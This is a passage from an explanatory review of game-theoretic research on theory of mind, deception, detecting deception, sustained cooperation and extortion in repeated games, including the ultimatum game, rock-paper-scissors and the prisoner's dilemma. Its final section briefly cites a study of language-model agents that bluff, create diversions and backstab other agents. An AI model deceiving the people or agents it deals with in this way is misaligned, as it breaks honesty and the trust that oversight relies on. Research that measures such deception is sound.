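Accuracy was lower with partners who adapt to the observer's moves. A wrong hypothesis about such a partner may match the truth except in situations that the observer never creates. Accuracy improved when the observer chose its moves at random, which created more of these situations.

The ultimatum receiver has this problem because it accepts every offer from a supposedly random sender and so never sees how the sender responds to a rejection. It would give up very little by rejecting an offer of 0.1 as a test. However, a deceiver that expected the test could ignore the rejection, as a random sender would.

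### Why the number of rounds matters

Small deceptions take much longer to detect than large ones. If a sender averages 0.3 instead of the expected 0.5, the receiver's total should fall below the 1% limit after about 14 rounds. If the sender averages 0.4, this takes about 54 rounds. Halving the amount taken quadruples the time needed, because the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while random variation in the total grows only with the square root of that number.

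In a one-shot game, the receiver has no pattern to compress and only one payoff to check. With ω = 0.1, it would exclude the random sender only after an offer of 0 or 1, although a random sender makes those two offers as often as any others. The receiver also couldn't use the alarm to threaten the sender with future losses. A receiver that could commit in advance to refusing anything below 0.4 might still get a good offer, but by bargaining rather than by detecting deception.

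## Does deeper theory of mind help the deceiver or the detector?

A receiver could also try to reason more deeply than the deceiver instead of raising an alarm. In the 2024 simulations by Alon and colleagues, a DoM(2) receiver could simulate the DoM(1) sender's masquerade, so it recognised the deception and responded with its own. A receiver with a threshold of 0 rejected low offers as if its threshold were 0.35. The sender could model only DoM(0) receivers, so it believed the receiver's threshold was 0.35, and a sender with a high threshold raised its offers. The sender still kept the larger share because it never had to offer more than 0.4, but the gap between their shares shrank.

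A sender benefited from reasoning one level deeper than a DoM(0) receiver, and a receiver benefited from reasoning one level deeper than that sender. But adding another level isn't always better, because the extra depth may gain nothing or may lead the player to misjudge a simpler partner.

### Choosing a level during play

In their 2013 simulations, de Weerd and colleagues used four competitive games: rock-paper-scissors, two variants with five moves, and a bidding game. Agents played the same opponent 20 times in a row, or 50 times in the bidding game. They call the rock-paper-scissors games "repeated single-shot" games, which fall between one-shot and fully repeated play. Each game has its own payoff, and an agent remembers earlier games but tries only to win the current one. It can therefore learn how its opponent thinks, but it never loses a game on purpose to mislead its opponent about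 the next. The simulations test whether deeper theory of mind helps an agent predict its opponent, but they don't cover deception sustained over many games.

Ann doesn't commit herself to one level. Suppose she is a ToM₁ agent. Bob's past moves lead her to expect rock with a probability of 50%, paper with 30% and scissors with 20%, so from memory alone she would play paper. But when she puts herself in Bob's place, she predicts that he will play paper. She combines the two forecasts:

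belief in the predicted move = (1 − c) × belief from memory + c

belief in any other move = (1 − c) × belief from memory

Here c is her confidence in her first-order prediction. If c is 0.9, her belief that Bob will play paper rises to 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9, or 93%, and she plays scissors.

After each game, Ann multiplies her confidence, c, by 1 − s, where s is her learning speed, and adds s if her prediction was right. With s at 0.6, her confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.96 if Bob plays paper and falls to 0.36 if he doesn't. A ToM₂ agent keeps a separate confidence for its second-order prediction. It raises that confidence only if the second-order prediction was right and the first-order one was wrong, so it adopts a more complicated account of its opponent only when a simpler one fails.

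### Where extra levels stop paying

De Weerd's group matched each agent with an opponent one level below. In rock-paper-scissors, a ToM₁ agent beat a ToM₀ opponent on average as long as its learning speed was above 0.1. It won almost every game when both learned fast, because a fast-learning ToM₀ opponent reacts mostly to the last move and is easy to predict. ToM₂ agents did nearly as well against ToM₁ opponents. But ToM₃ agents had only a small advantage over ToM₂ opponents, and when ToM₄ agents played ToM₃ opponents, the faster learner tended to win whatever its level.

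Agents gained as little from the third and fourth levels of theory of mind in a five-move variant of rock-paper-scissors as in the standard game, so the small gain doesn't seem to come from having only three moves to predict. The pattern was the same in the bidding game, where both players hold tokens worth 1 to 5 and use one in each of five rounds, and the higher token wins the round.

The third level adds little because a ToM₂ opponent keeps changing strategy. Suppose Ann is a ToM₃ agent and Bob a ToM₂ agent. Both start by playing from memory and gradually move up to second-order reasoning. All of Bob's predictions then begin to fail, because he would need third-order reasoning to predict her. He loses confidence in them and goes back to playing from memory. When Ann drops to first-order reasoning to exploit this, Bob can predict her again and his confidence returns. He never works out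 what she is doing, but he changes strategy too often for her to exploit him for long.

Deeper theory of mind also helps less against an unpredictable opponent. In the other five-move variant, two different moves beat each move, so an agent that correctly reads its opponent's beliefs may still face two likely replies. Agents with theory of mind generally gained less in that variant. An opponent who plays at random breaks even on average in all four games, however deeply the other player reasons.

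In simulations, the gains from deeper theory of mind fade at about the level where people seem to stop. Most participants in the signalling game by Top and colleagues seemed to stop at second-order reasoning.

### When memory is enough

De Weerd's group found that, in the simplest games, remembering more of an opponent's past behaviour seemed to help an agent more than representing the opponent's mental states. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) examined when this stops being true. The study used Colored Trails, a negotiation game on a board of 25 coloured tiles. To enter a tile, a player hands in a chip of the same colour. Players earn 50 points for reaching their goal or lose 10 for each tile they fall short, and every unused chip is worth 5 points. Two rivals each offer to exchange chips with a third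 player, the responder, who accepts the offer that helps her more or rejects both.

A ToM₀ rival predicts whether the responder will accept an offer from how often she has accepted it before. If she has accepted it 220 times out of 250, he estimates an 88% chance that she will accept it again. A ToM₁ rival considers what she needs and what the other rival will probably offer. In one example, he can gain 75 points from an offer that gives her 55, or 70 points from one that gives her 60. He expects the other rival to offer her 55 half the time and something unacceptable otherwise. The first offer would then tie half the time and lose half of those ties, so it would succeed 75% of the time and be worth about 56 points on average. The second would always succeed, so it would be worth 70.

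The agents played 1,000 practice games before the scored game. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same, a ToM₀ agent facing a ToM₀ rival gained an average of 14.8 points from negotiating, and a ToM₁ agent gained 16.8. When they changed every game, the ToM₀ agent gained nothing and the ToM₁ agent gained 22.0. There are about 300 quadrillion possible boards, so the ToM₀ agent almost never saw the same one twice. It kept asking for all of the responder's chips because it had not learned from experience that she would refuse.

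A simple reaction can replace mind-reading in a fixed prisoner's dilemma too. Ann can play tit-for-tat, cooperating in round one and then copying Bob's last action. If he defects in all ten rounds, she falls behind only in the first, and she finishes with 9 points to his 14. If he always cooperates, both get 30. She doesn't need to know why he defects, because a defection means the same thing in every round and the same reply works each time.

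Many relationships do change, however. Two PhD students who work together on a project may later compete for the same job. This example comes from Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, who argue that fixed repeated games don't reward theory of mind and that varying games do. They ran a tournament in which pairs of agents played 100 rounds with new payoffs each time. In every round, each agent chose A or B. The tit-for-tat agent copied its partner's last letter, whatever that choice now led to. The other agents tried to maximise

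own payoff + g × partner's payoff

where g is 1 for an altruist, 0 for an egoist and −1 for a spiteful agent. Some of them assumed that their partner chose at random. Others had theory of mind, so they inferred the partner's g from its choices and used it to predict the next one. Qi and Vul call this level 1, but it is closest to DoM(0) in the terms of Alon's group, because the imagined partner has no beliefs about the agent.

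The table compares tit-for-tat with the two kinds of egoist. In the evolutionary simulation, agents with higher payoffs became more common.

| Games | Average payoffs | Result of the evolutionary simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemmas with varying payoffs | All three similar | Tit-for-tat dominates |
| Symmetric two-choice games | Both egoists ahead of tit-for-tat | About 70% egoists without theory of mind, 30% with it |
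| All two-choice games | Theory of mind generally ahead, tit-for-tat no better than random choice | Egoists with theory of mind dominate |

Knowing a partner's goals remains useful when the payoffs change, while knowing only that the partner usually chooses A does not. Monte, Robalino and Robson (2012) similarly conclude in *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* that theory of mind gives a clear advantage in environments where new strategic situations keep arising.

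The table's first row is weaker evidence that theory of mind is useless in a fixed game, because Qi and Vul's agents considered only the current round. The egoists therefore nearly always defected in a prisoner's dilemma. If they had foreseen that tit-for-tat would retaliate, they would have cooperated and earned more.

Theory of mind can also help in a game that hardly changes. In Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, where only the stakes varied, receivers who considered when a lie would benefit the sender most did better than those who relied only on the sender's record.

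### Deceivers against investigators

None of the agents in these tournaments tries to deceive. Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) compares the two sides directly in the Evolutionary Deception Game, where some agents deceive, others investigate deception, and both can have different levels of theory of mind. Investigators need to be one level higher than deceivers to dominate them. The ultimatum game suggests why. A receiver has to simulate a DoM(1) sender to recognise its masquerade, which requires a DoM(2) agent. If deceivers then add a level, investigators need another one too, which leads to an arms race.

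Investigators also have to pay for their checks, which can keep deception alive even when they catch it. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, show this with a related game, Deceiver's Game X, in which agents have fixed strategies instead of levels of reasoning. Truth-tellers are honest and check nothing, while investigators are honest and check what others say. The payoffs measure each player's advantage over the other, so one player's gain is the other's loss:

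deceiver against truth-teller: β − θ

truth-teller against investigator: γ

deceiver against investigator: (1 − ε) × (γ − θ)

Here β is the benefit of deceiving someone, θ the cost of deceiving, γ the cost of investigating and ε a penalty for exposure. Song's group set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.25. With θ at 0.4 and no penalty, the payoffs are:

| | Against a deceiver | Against a truth-teller | Against an investigator |
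|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Truth-teller | −0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Investigator | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0 |

The game works like rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs. Deceivers exploit truth-tellers, investigators catch deceivers, and truth-tellers do better than investigators because checking lowers an investigator's payoff. When investigators make deception rare, truth-tellers spread and deception becomes profitable again. The three strategies have the same average payoff when 50% of agents deceive, 30% tell the truth and 20% investigate. Song's group simulated 900 agents who tended to copy more successful ones, and the population kept cycling among the three strategies.

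The cycle depends on θ, the cost of deceiving. Deceivers beat both other types if θ is below 0.25, and truth-tellers do if it is above 0.5.

Adding the exposure penalty did not stop the cycle and moved the population away from truth-telling. This is because, when deceiving costs more than investigating, γ − θ in the formula is negative, so a larger ε reduces the deceiver's loss. At ε = 0.8, the loss shrinks from 0.15 to 0.03, and the balance point moves to 66% deceivers and 8% truth-tellers. We can therefore infer little from this result about penalties that do hurt deceivers.

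Song's group also added agents who never changed their strategy. On a square grid where each agent had four neighbours, making 13% of agents permanent truth-tellers raised the share of deceivers among the others to 85%, because these truth-tellers gave deceivers a steady supply of victims. When 29% were permanent investigators, 66% of the others told the truth.

Whether detectors can deter deception depends on the deceiver's motives as well as on costs. According to Song and colleagues, earlier work found that detectors can deter agents who care only about their own payoffs, but probably not agents who would accept a loss to leave others worse off. Deceiver's Game X counts only relative advantage, so it represents conditions that favour deception.

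The value of deeper reasoning also depends on how much a deceiver can make others believe. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) assumes that a successful deceiver can make its victim expect any action, even one that nobody in the population ever takes. Deeper reasoners would probably have a smaller advantage if deception were less powerful.

Experiments with people suggest that detecting deception is harder than deceiving. In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025) had participants play suspects or detectives. Suspects with something to hide changed their behaviour strategically, much as a model of recursive reasoning predicted. Detectives became less certain when a suspect might be deceptive, and Teo's group concludes that people plan deceptive actions well but struggle to reason about such plans. This fits the idea that a detector needs an extra level of reasoning, although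 the detectives' uncertainty could have other causes.

### Seeing plots in innocent behaviour

A player can also over-mentalise, which means attributing more reasoning to a partner than the partner has done. Alon's group gives the example of waving to a friend in the street who doesn't wave back. The friend may not have seen you. If you assume more thought on the friend's part, you may conclude that the friend saw you and chose to ignore you. At the next level, you may suspect that the friend followed you there to upset you.

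In the ultimatum game, the DoM(2) receiver believes that its partner is either a DoM(1) sender or a random one. It doesn't consider the simple threshold senders, although a DoM(0) receiver models them accurately.

| True sender | DoM(0) receiver | DoM(2) receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Recognises it after about 2 rounds | Recognises it after about 5 rounds |
| Threshold | Recognises it and rejects offers until they rise | Takes it for random and accepts low offers |
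| DoM(1), posing as random | Takes it for random and accepts low offers | Recognises it and bargains for more |

In the first row, the DoM(2) receiver's suspicion is misplaced. A DoM(1) sender would pretend to be random, so the receiver needs more evidence before it believes that a random sender really is random.

The receiver loses more in the second row. A threshold sender's opening offer is too low to be a DoM(1) sender's masquerade, so the receiver can only conclude that the sender is random. It therefore accepts nearly every offer and never sees how the sender responds to a rejection, which would have corrected its mistake.

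In the earlier example, a receiver earned 2.4 units more from a threshold sender by holding out for 0.5 than by settling for 0.1, so a receiver that over-mentalises could lose about that much. Against a DoM(1) sender, a DoM(0) receiver got 1.4 units there, and a DoM(2) receiver could get at most 4.8, since the sender never has to offer more than 0.4. If all senders were either deceivers or threshold senders, the deeper receiver would earn more on average only if more than about 41% were deceivers, even with that maximum gain of 3.4.

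Alon's group proposes that paranoia may come from applying theory of mind too much (over-mentalising) rather than from lacking it. The simulations support only part of this. The receiver suspects a harmless random sender for longer than it should, but its most damaging mistake looks more like helplessness, because it stops trying to influence a partner who would have responded. The simulations also include no human players. Alon's group suggests having people play against computer senders that reason at different depths, and predicts that those with more paranoid tendencies will more often reason too deeply about a simple partner.

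Alon's group concludes that random behaviour makes the DoM(2) receiver suspicious only if the receiver sees it as deliberate. When all the non-random agents in the simulations acted much more erratically, the receiver mistook a random sender for a DoM(1) sender making unintentional errors.

The error depends on the receiver's fixed assumption about its partner's depth. The agents in the 2013 rock-paper-scissors simulations are less likely to make it, because they keep their simpler predictions and return to them when the deeper ones fail. A DoM(2) receiver would be similarly protected if it included all lower levels among its hypotheses, as suggested for false alarms, though this takes more calculation.

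### One round, rivals and partners

In the 2013 simulations, agents started with random beliefs and no confidence in their higher-order predictions, so a ToM₄ agent played its first game as a ToM₀ agent would. In a one-shot game, its deeper theory of mind would have given it no advantage. People can use theory of mind in a single round because they arrive with expectations about others. Senders in the marble game, for example, fitted their lies to what a stranger could see. But people have to guess how deeply the stranger reasons, and with only one round they can't correct a wrong guess.

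Over many rounds, the value of deeper theory of mind also depends on whether the players are rivals or partners. Rivals benefit from being hard to predict, which makes simple memory less useful and theory of mind more useful, whereas partners benefit from being predictable. De Weerd and colleagues use this difference to explain why higher levels usually help less in cooperative games. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, also found that cooperation favours lower levels. In competition, they found that an informational cost kept the most sophisticated agents from fully exploiting simpler ones, so very deep reasoning may not be worthwhile even if the extra thinking takes no effort.

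Colored Trails mixes the two situations, since each rival has to outbid the other but also make an offer that the responder likes. On the fixed board, two ToM₂ rivals each gained 14.4 points on average, slightly less than the 15.0 for two ToM₀ rivals. The responder, who used no theory of mind, gained 28.1 points with the ToM₂ rivals, compared with 21.4 with the ToM₀ rivals.

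## How can lasting cooperation be told from a temporary show of it?

If Bob has cooperated with Ann for thirty rounds, he may care about her, he may be reciprocating her cooperation, or he may have worked out that he gains more by cooperating for now. In the last case, he will defect as soon as that changes. To judge his motives, Ann needs to know when a purely selfish player would cooperate, because cooperation in those rounds is weak evidence of any other motive.

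### When a selfish player keeps cooperating

In the endless game between Ann and Bob, her threat to defect for ever after one defection (a "grim trigger") works on a selfish Bob if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. The same comparison works for any payoffs. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. If Bob defects, he gets T once and P from then on, so he keeps cooperating if

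R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which means δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

The threat is credible because once Bob expects Ann to defect for ever, he can't gain by cooperating alone, and neither can she. Every round of an endless game also looks the same to Bob, so if defecting doesn't benefit him in round one, it won't in round fifty either. He may therefore cooperate indefinitely without caring about Ann.

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) tested whether people respond to these incentives. In the experiment, 390 students in Los Angeles played prisoner's dilemmas anonymously, with a new partner for each game. In half the sessions, a die roll after each round decided whether the pair continued, with a chance of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, pairs knew they would play exactly one, two or four rounds, matching the average lengths of the die-roll games. In the die-roll games, students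 cooperated in 9% of choices when there was no chance of another round, 27% when the chance was 1/2 and 37% when it was 3/4. These figures leave out the first three games in each condition, when students were still learning.

| Share of players cooperating | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 chance of another round | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
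| Exactly one round | 10% | | | |

The number of rounds alone doesn't explain these results. Both groups in the first two rows could expect four rounds on average, but the group without a known last round cooperated more in round one. By round four, people in the fixed games cooperated about as rarely as people who played only once.

Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs. T was 100 points in both, but R and P were 65 and 35 in the first set and 75 and 45 in the second. The formula gives thresholds of 35/65, or 0.54, and 25/55, or 0.45. With a 1/2 chance of another round, selfish players can therefore sustain mutual cooperation only with the second set. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. But both defected in 56% of rounds even with the second set, so passing the threshold doesn't make cooperation likely. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely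 Repeated Games* reports a similar experiment in which each person played between 23 and 77 repeated games. Where selfish players couldn't sustain cooperation, it fell to low levels as people gained experience.

If 9% of choices are cooperative when no further rounds are possible and 37% are when there is a good chance of another, about three-quarters of the cooperation in the longer games depended on the prospect of more rounds. That cooperation wasn't necessarily selfish, since some people may be willing to repay cooperation but unwilling to trust a stranger in a single round. As Dal Bó notes, two players who cooperate throughout could both be cooperating unconditionally or both be following the grim trigger.

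### Passing for a reciprocator

When both players know which round is the last, selfish players should defect from the start, by the backward reasoning described earlier. Yet a third of the students in the four-round games cooperated in round one. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that such players could be both selfish and rational if one of them thinks there is a small chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat.

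Suppose n rounds remain and Bob is in fact selfish, but Ann thinks there is a probability q that he is a true tit-for-tat player. She could cooperate until Bob first defects, and then defect for good. Compared with the 1 point per round that each gets when both defect, this would earn her 2 extra points in every round against a true tit-for-tat player and lose her at most 1 point in total against a selfish one. On average she gains at least 2qn − 1 points, which is 19 if q is 10% and n is 100. She therefore has a good reason to cooperate even though she thinks Bob is probably selfish.

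Bob can work this out. If he defects while Ann is still cooperating, he gains at most 4 points in that round. But a tit-for-tat player would never have done this, so Ann then knows that he is selfish, and both defect until the end. If he imitates tit-for-tat instead, he can never fall more than 5 points behind Ann, so he shares in whatever she gains. Allowing for the worst case at each step, the proof guarantees him at least 2q(n − 2) − 8 points. Imitation is therefore better for certain if

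2q(n − 2) − 8 > 4, which means n > 6/q + 2

With q at 10%, Bob imitates tit-for-tat whenever more than 62 rounds remain. That means the first 38 rounds of a 100-round game and the first 938 of a 1,000-round game. He probably continues for longer, since Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose.

Ann learns nothing about Bob's type during those rounds. A selfish Bob and a real reciprocator act the same way, so her estimate stays at 10% throughout. The board that appointed a candidate for three rounds had the same problem, but Ann's may last for hundreds of rounds.

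Ann may also cooperate after realising that Bob is only pretending. Kreps and colleagues consider a case in which she knows that Bob is selfish, but he isn't sure that she knows. He imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she acts as if he has succeeded because the pretence benefits her too. Kreps and colleagues also consider a case in which Bob knows that she knows, but she isn't sure that he does. Both then keep up the pretence, although neither is deceived. An outsider therefore can't conclude from Ann's cooperation that she believes in Bob's good intentions.

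The result depends on what kind of partner Ann thinks Bob might be. If her only doubt is whether Bob enjoys mutual cooperation, and both know that she doesn't, they defect throughout. If each doubts whether the other enjoys it, early cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Uncertainty about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that this happens even if the number of rounds is only slightly short of common knowledge. The number is common knowledge if each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

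In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model with human players and concluded that it predicts their behaviour well.

### Where the two come apart

A selfish Bob cooperates only while defecting would lose him more than it gains him. Suppose the chance of another round is always 3/4 and Ann follows the grim trigger. If she catches him defecting, he loses 2 points in every later round, an expected loss of 2 × (0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 6 points. Defecting in an ordinary round gains him only 2. Ann can learn about his motives from situations that change either figure.

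In a known last round, a player has no future cooperation to lose by defecting. A selfish Bob therefore defects, while a tit-for-tat player cooperates if Ann cooperated in the round before. This move separates the two completely, but usually too late to help Ann. A drop in cooperation near the end also doesn't show how many players were pretending. In the four-round games above, some of those who stopped cooperating were probably reciprocators whose partners had defected first.

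Raising the stakes changes what Bob can gain by defecting. If every payoff in one round is w times its usual size, a selfish Bob gains 2w points by defecting, so he defects once w is above 3. The reciprocator in the earlier worked example disliked cheating a cooperator as much as losing 4 points, so he would cooperate until w reached 5. Ann could therefore tell which of the two she faces from a round with four times the usual stakes. She could not tell from a round with twice the stakes, where both would cooperate, or six times, where both would defect. If Bob defects in the test round, she gets nothing from it.

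Bob can expect to lose less from a defection if Ann might not discover it. If he thinks the chance that she will ever find out is less than one in three, his expected loss is below 2 points and he does better by defecting. In the standard game, Ann would see the defection at once from her own payoff. Outside the laboratory, results often arrive late or depend partly on luck. In those cases, what Bob does when he believes nobody can check is better evidence than a long public record of whether his cooperation will last.

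If Ann defects by mistake, she learns from Bob's response which rule he follows. An unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating, a tit-for-tat player retaliates once, and a grim-trigger player never cooperates again. She doesn't learn why he follows that rule, because a selfish player imitating tit-for-tat also has to retaliate. In the 1982 model, if Bob forgave her, she would know that he was not the tit-for-tat player.

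Bob may also defect by mistake, and Ann then has to decide whether he meant it.

### Inferring intent from a series of moves

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that makes this judgement, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the action with the highest value of

own payoff + b × partner's payoff

where b is its current probability that the partner is a Bayesian Reciprocator too. If it can pay 1 point to give the partner 3, it does so when b is above 1/3. It starts with b at 1/2, so it begins by cooperating, and after each move it revises its beliefs:

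new belief in type U ∝ P(action | U, game, partner's beliefs) × old belief in U

Considering the partner's beliefs helps the agent tell selfishness from distrust. If Bob refuses to help at the first opportunity, he is probably selfish. If he refuses just after Ann has refused to help him, he may be a reciprocator who has begun to doubt her. The agent avoids an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs by assuming that both players believe what an outsider would conclude from the events they both saw.

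The model allows for mistakes by giving every unintended action a small probability. Suppose that 5% of actions go wrong and that Ann considers only two types of partner, reciprocators and selfish players who always mean to defect. She starts at 50% for each. If Bob defects in round one, her probability that he is a reciprocator falls to 5%. If he cooperates three times and then defects, it is still 99.7%, so she treats the defection as a mistake, whereas tit-for-tat would retaliate in both cases.

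In simulations, the Bayesian Reciprocator usually identified selfish partners within a few interactions. It took longer to tell unconditional altruists from other Bayesian Reciprocators, because both start by cooperating. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then let more successful types spread through a population whose members faced a new set of payoffs in every interaction. Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs met for at least three rounds. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation among simple rules such as tit-for-tat collapsed when more than about 10% of actions went wrong, but the Bayesian Reciprocator still beat all its competitors when errors were two to three times as common.

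Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a player can't fake this kind of cooperation without adopting it. That holds for their selfish type, which considers only the current game and so never gives up points to build a reputation. A patient selfish player could fake it much better. In the two-type example, if Bob cooperates three times and then defects in every other round, Ann's confidence in him never drops below 99.7% after round two. By round 20 he has defected nine times. A partner with a 5% error rate would do so in about one game in five million, but Ann's only other explanation fits even worse. The ultimatum receiver had the same problem. Adding the patient type to Ann's list would expose this crude trick, but not the player in the 1982 model, who does nothing she could detect until near the end.

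*Messages and changes of plan.* Bob's approach may change during the game. Mathema, Goodrich and Crandall (2020), in *Predicting Plans and Actions in Two-Player Repeated Games*, allow for this with a Bayes filter, which they built to track S#, a program that learns to cooperate and exchanges messages with its partner before each move. S# switches between several strategies, each with its own internal states, such as proposing a deal or punishing a breach. The observer keeps a probability for every state s and updates it twice a round, after the messages and after the moves:

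new belief in s′ ∝ P(observation | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, events) × old belief in s

The sum covers every state that S# might have been in before. To predict a plan, the observer adds up the probabilities of the states behind each strategy to find the most likely one. The observer then checks whether that strategy leads or follows, where leading means punishing a partner who deviates from its offer.

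In records of 24 prisoner's dilemmas of 51 rounds each, the filter predicted 89% of the moves of S# and 88% of those of human players. It identified whether S# was leading or following 88% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate its skill, because half of the players took the same action in more than three-quarters of their rounds, and assuming that everyone plays tit-for-tat worked nearly as well. The filter had a clear advantage only with players who varied their moves more.

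The filter was least accurate with people who broke their stated plans about half the time. Its accuracy for them was 68%, or 71% when it ignored their messages, compared with 93% for people who lied less. The filter also attributed the same intention, maximising payoffs, to every player, because all the strategies that S# uses in this game have that aim. The study therefore shows that an observer can predict cooperation without finding out what motivates it.

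*Depth of reasoning.* A partner may also fail to cooperate because he doesn't expect anyone else to. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a less valuable rabbit alone. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, model hunters of different orders. A first-order hunter ignores the other's goals, a second-order hunter assumes a first-order partner, and so on. In their simulations, low-order pairs went after the rabbit and high-order pairs after the stag. A hunter infers the partner's order, k, from how well each order explains the moves so far:

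P(k | moves) ∝ P(move 1 | k) × P(move 2 | k) × …

An adaptive hunter estimates the other hunter's order of theory of mind, then plays one order higher, up to a fixed limit. When both simulated hunters adapted in this way, each identified the other's order after about 20 moves. An observer watching hunters with fixed strategies needed about 60 moves, because the rabbit and the stag lay in the same direction from the starting point, so the early moves fitted either goal.

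Six volunteers played a stag hunt with two computer partners, one that went for rabbits unless both hunters were near the stag, and one that pursued the stag even when a rabbit was close. A model in which people kept revising their estimate of the partner fit their moves better than one in which they used a fixed strategy. The sample is tiny, and a stag hunt offers no reward for betraying a partner who is already hunting the stag. Yoshida and colleagues also show that an agent without any theory of mind would behave the same way if it placed the right value on its partner's success, so moves that seem to come from deep reasoning could come from simple goodwill.

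### Cooperation at an unfair price

These models mostly ask whether a partner will cooperate. A partner can also cooperate often enough to keep Ann interested while taking most of the benefit. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of strategies that guarantee such a split. In one of their examples, Bob looks only at the previous round and cooperates with these probabilities:

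| Previous round | Bob's points above 1 | Ann's points above 1 | Bob's figure minus 3 × Ann's | Chance that Bob cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| Only Bob cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Only Ann cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 27% |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Each probability starts from what Bob has just done (1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting) and adds 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. Over a long game, his rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so these adjustments must average out to zero. The fourth column then averages zero as well, which means that

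Bob's average − 1 = 3 × (Ann's average − 1)

This holds whatever Ann does. If she always cooperates, Bob cooperates in 64% of rounds and averages 3.73 points, while she averages 1.91. If she always defects, both average 1. A partner who adjusts her play to raise her own score therefore tends to end up cooperating fully, which also earns Bob the most.

Extortion can't be recognised from a single move, so Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, look for it in the history of play. They count how often a player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round and measure how far these rates are from those of the nearest extortionate strategy. As a rough check, an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, and its probabilities of cooperating after the two outcomes in which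 only one player cooperated sum to less than 1.

The method needs a long record. In one 20-round example, a known extortioner cooperated in one of five cases where its true probability of cooperating was 1/2, and the estimated rates didn't match any extortionate strategy. Knight and colleagues ran test matches of 2,000 rounds and repeated each one 60 times. In a tournament of 204 strategies, one standard extortioner outscored its opponent in 85% of matches but came 200th on total points because it so often got stuck in mutual defection. The top strategies extorted weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones, so if Bob is fair to one partner, that doesn't guarantee he will be fair to the next.

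If Ann recognises the extortion, she can refuse to cooperate until Bob offers better terms. While she refuses, she loses 0.91 points a round compared with full cooperation, and he loses 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game in which she turns down an unfair offer. Refusing makes sense only if she believes that Bob is watching and could change his strategy. If he has fixed it and, in their phrase, "gone to lunch", refusing won't get her better terms. Ann can use theory of mind to judge whether there is anyone to bargain with, which the receiver in the ultimatum game also needed to know about its sender.

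People do resist extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a program, without telling them what kind of opponent they faced. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous, meaning they rewarded cooperation about as strongly but were not designed to finish ahead. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 68% with the generous ones. The extortionate programs beat their human partners but earned less than the generous programs. Against the most extortionate program, each 10-point drop in a student's cooperation rate cost the program 2.9 cents a round and the student 1.1 cents.

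*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found the reverse in a longer game where people knew they were playing a computer. After some learning, they cooperated with extortionate and generous programs at similar rates, and more than half of the extortionate programs earned a higher average than mutual cooperation would have given them. This fits the ultimatum comparison, since people have little reason to punish a program that can't respond. But a longer game also gives people more time to discover that cooperating raises their earnings.

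Human players also try extortion. In the experiments reported in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), they succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium, so that the victim's best reply is to go along with it. In the other games, their attempts only made cooperation break down.

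## When does a false announcement stop being deceptive?

If Bob has promised to cooperate nine times and defected every time, Ann probably won't believe his tenth promise. If he breaks that one too, his announcement is as false as the first, but it may no longer deceive her. Researchers define deception in several ways, and whether the tenth promise counts depends on the definition.

### Definitions of deception

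The simplest test compares a player's announcement with what the player then did. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) applies it to language-model agents that can attack each other. An agent bluffs if it announces an attack and doesn't carry it out, creates a diversion if it attacks a different target from the one it named, and backstabs if it signals peace and then attacks. Researchers can run this test on any record of play, but it doesn't show whether anyone was deceived.

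The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deception in this sense has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) starts from a psychological definition, in which deception is a deliberate attempt to create or maintain such a belief, "whether successful or not".

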